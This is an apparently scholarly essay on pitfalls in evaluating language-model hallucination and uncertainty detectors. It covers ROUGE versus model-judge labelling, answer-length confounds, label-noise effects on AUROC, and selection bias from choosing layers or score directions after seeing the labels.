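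Such an effect is surprising in the first layer. No earlier layer has combined the tokens, so the first layer's attention weights depend only on which tokens the text contains and their positions, and cannot reflect whether a passage supports a claim. The weights can change when the answer's last word also occurs in the passage, which would be a much simpler form of the effect that Aiersilan describes.

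The form of the answers could also explain this. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones. If the wrong answers are often full sentences ending in a full stop and the right ones are often bare names, the two groups would usually end in different kinds of token. The first layer's attention depends directly on that last token. Length alone would probably matter less. Under uniform attention, ten extra tokens raise the entropy of a 200-token text from 5.30 to 5.35, whereas texts of 100 and 300 tokens differ in entropy by 1.10, so differences in passage length would hide the effect.

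Neither study tested this hypothesis. The weaker results elsewhere fit both explanations, because the synthetic set has no passage and its true and false statements differ in only one word. Keeping HaluEval's passages but rewriting the wrong answers in the same form as the right ones would help separate the two explanations.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue more broadly that wrong answers can be recognized from their surface text. A baseline that measures only word overlap had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but it uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. (The printed formula compares the wrong answer with the reference and gives one number per pair, which would produce an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the program presumably compares each answer with the reference separately.) An answer that matches the reference is right by definition, so the 0.98 is little evidence that wording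 alone reveals an error.

In another, more informative experiment, they trained a probe called DRIFT on the differences between hidden states at several layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The supplied errors were clearly easier to detect, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. The exact figures need caution, because the paper gives DRIFT's AUROC on the medical set as 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

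### Labels that depend on length

Having the model write its own answers brings a new problem, because a program then has to decide which ones are right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how mistakes in this step affect the AUROC. Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled right really are right, and a share b of those labelled wrong really are wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

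measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1)(A − ½)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and A = 0.8, the measured AUROC is 0.65, so labelling errors can make a good score look weak. The ranking of different scores stays the same on average if a + b is above 1, because the errors shrink the gap between each score's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor.

Labelling mistakes that are related to the score can raise its AUROC. Suppose that half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and that half of each group are right. Answer length then has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the program marks every long answer wrong but labels the short ones accurately, two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are long, while all those labelled right are short. Length now has an AUROC of 2/3 + ½ × 1/3, or 0.83, although it still doesn't predict which answers are right. Any uncertainty score that rises with length gets part of the same increase.

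ROUGE-L can label a correct answer wrong because it is long. If the reference is a single word and the model's answer contains it among L words, the usual form of ROUGE-L gives a score of 2/(L + 1). *The Illusion of Progress* uses the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", where the reference is "1813". This twelve-word answer scores 0.15, so it counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.3, as does every answer of six or more words against a one-word reference. At the stricter threshold of 0.5 in *INSIDE*, three words are enough to fail. ROUGE-L can also label a wrong answer correct, as when "23 episodes" passes at 0.3 against the reference "24 episodes".

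*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE labels with those of a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, the judge marked 39.0% of Mistral-7B's answers right, and ROUGE marked 7.8% right. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge's agreement with three human annotators was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was chosen to include many conflicts between the two methods, so ROUGE would agree better with the annotators on a random sample.

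The table gives AUROCs for the two sets of labels when the prompt contains no example answers. Length is the length of the judged answer alone.

| Questions | Model | EigenScore, ROUGE | EigenScore, judge | Length, ROUGE | Length, judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
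| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.726 | 0.707 |

Under ROUGE labels, answer length alone beats EigenScore in every row. With the judge's labels, EigenScore's AUROC falls by 0.02 to 0.20 and that of length falls further, so EigenScore comes out ahead in three of the four rows. Overlap-based labels can explain why some published AUROCs for EigenScore are so high, but EigenScore stays well above chance (0.5) in every row with either set of labels.

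The paper's headline percentages exaggerate the losses because they are calculated relative to the lower, judge-based AUROC instead of the original. For EigenScore with Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC fell by 0.204 from 0.873, a loss of 23%, but the paper reports 30.4%. The largest reported drop, 45.9% for perplexity, is 31% of the original AUROC.

EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. This fits EigenScore's sensitivity to wording, because longer answers can be worded in more ways. The correlation does not show that EigenScore measures only length, because models may also write more when they are unsure, which would make length itself a sign of uncertainty.

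The usefulness of answer length seems to depend on the prompt. When the researchers added five examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.716 to 0.730 for Llama under the judge's labels, close to EigenScore's 0.733 to 0.762. For Mistral, average length beat EigenScore on two of three datasets. But Santilli and colleagues found that length baselines ranked last with model judges, although they were competitive under overlap-based labels. They had asked for one brief but complete sentence, whereas the first group had asked for an answer as brief as possible. Complete sentences probably vary less in length, which would make length less informative.

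The example answers changed other results too. For Llama on the same questions from Natural Questions, the AUROC of LLM-Check's score based on the hidden states of a single answer rose from 0.515, which is close to chance, to 0.690 under the judge's labels. Part of the rise may come from refusals, which the study counts as wrong answers. With the examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 questions instead of 139, and refusals grew from about 7% to 27% of its wrong answers. Finding refusals is easier than finding false statements and doesn't need an uncertainty score. But Mistral seldom refused under either prompt, and its AUROC still rose from 0.508 to 0.663, so the format of the answers must matter as well.

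Santilli and colleagues compared several labelling methods with human ratings of 450 answers, and model judges agreed best with the raters. They still advise checking a judge against people before using it on a new dataset. They also warn against using the same language model as both the judge and part of the uncertainty score, since its mistakes could then affect both in the same direction. To avoid judges, they suggest measuring the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains. This share doesn't depend on the answer's length, but a model can be marked correct by listing several candidates.

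### Choices made after seeing the labels

A useless score has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 by about one standard error. If a researcher computes it in both directions and reports the better one, the result is 0.5 plus the absolute size of the deviation. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8 standard errors. Choosing the best of many layers or heads adds more. The table shows the average result for useless scores, assuming that the layers and heads are independent:

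| Choice made after seeing the labels | Gain in standard errors | 100 wrong, 100 right | 500 wrong, 500 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better direction | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Best of 32 layers | 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Best of 32 layers, better direction | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Best of 1,024 heads, better direction | 3.4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so picking the best layer usually raises the AUROC by less than it would if the layers were independent. Even so, an AUROC of 0.60 on 200 answers is evidence of a signal if the layer was fixed in advance, but not if it was picked for having the highest AUROC on those answers.

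*The Illusion of Progress* appears to choose each score's direction so that its AUROC is at least 0.5. Its tables contain 216 AUROCs for individual datasets, and none is below 0.5, although more than a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.54. If the scores in that range were useless, about half of their AUROCs should fall below 0.5. Mistral's perplexity provides further evidence. It was lower for longer answers, and ROUGE labels mark long answers wrong, so its AUROC should be below 0.5 if high perplexity counts as doubt. The reported value on Natural Questions is 0.852. Most scores with AUROCs above 0.6 probably have the intended direction, but values just above 0.5 are best treated as chance.

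Reversing a score can also hide a fault in the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on how much hidden states vary over ten completions. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, which they note becomes 0.73 if the score is reversed. They attribute this to models repeating popular myths with little variation. But their test has one right and one wrong answer to each of 817 questions. If the completions depend only on the question, the variation is the same for both answers and cannot distinguish them.

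Another possible explanation is how they divided the data. They balanced the training and test sets by label, but they don't mention keeping the two answers to a question in the same set. If they didn't, most test items would have a partner in the training set with nearly the same features and the opposite label. A probe that had learned the partner's label would usually be wrong on the test item, which would push the AUROC well below 0.5. This is also a hypothesis, but if it is correct, the 0.73 comes from the split and would disappear on new questions.

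### Checks on a result near 0.5

In a test of a sampling-based score, the tested model has to write the labelled answers itself. When a score has a low AUROC, other scores on the same answers can show whether the test is at fault. All of Aiersilan's sampling-based scores were near chance, which suggests that the protocol was at fault. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.742 on the same answers for which LLM-Check's hidden-state score reached 0.515. The questions and labels evidently allowed a score to beat chance, so the problem is the hidden-state score or how it responds to that prompt.

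Every comparison should include the answer's token count as a baseline, since it needs almost no computation. A score can have an AUROC well above 0.5 and still add no information beyond length, so this check matters for good results as much as for poor ones. Agnimo and colleagues include a token count, and they also compute intervals for the difference in AUROC between two scores by resampling the same answers for both. If a resample happens to contain more easy questions, both AUROCs rise and the effect on their difference largely cancels out.

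Researchers can choose the direction and the layer using a separate set of questions, or fix them before seeing any results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu placed their probes at layers 60% to 85% of the way through the model and used the same fractions for all twelve models. A trained detector also needs a data split that keeps all answers to a question on the same side, as Agnimo and colleagues did for RAGTruth.

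Confidence intervals matter most for results near 0.5, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their full set of checks, including shuffled labels, only on AUROCs above 0.85. An interval from 0.48 to 0.52, measured on the model's own answers with human-checked labels, is good evidence that a score doesn't rank errors above right answers in that setting. An interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is compatible with both a useless score and a weak but real one.
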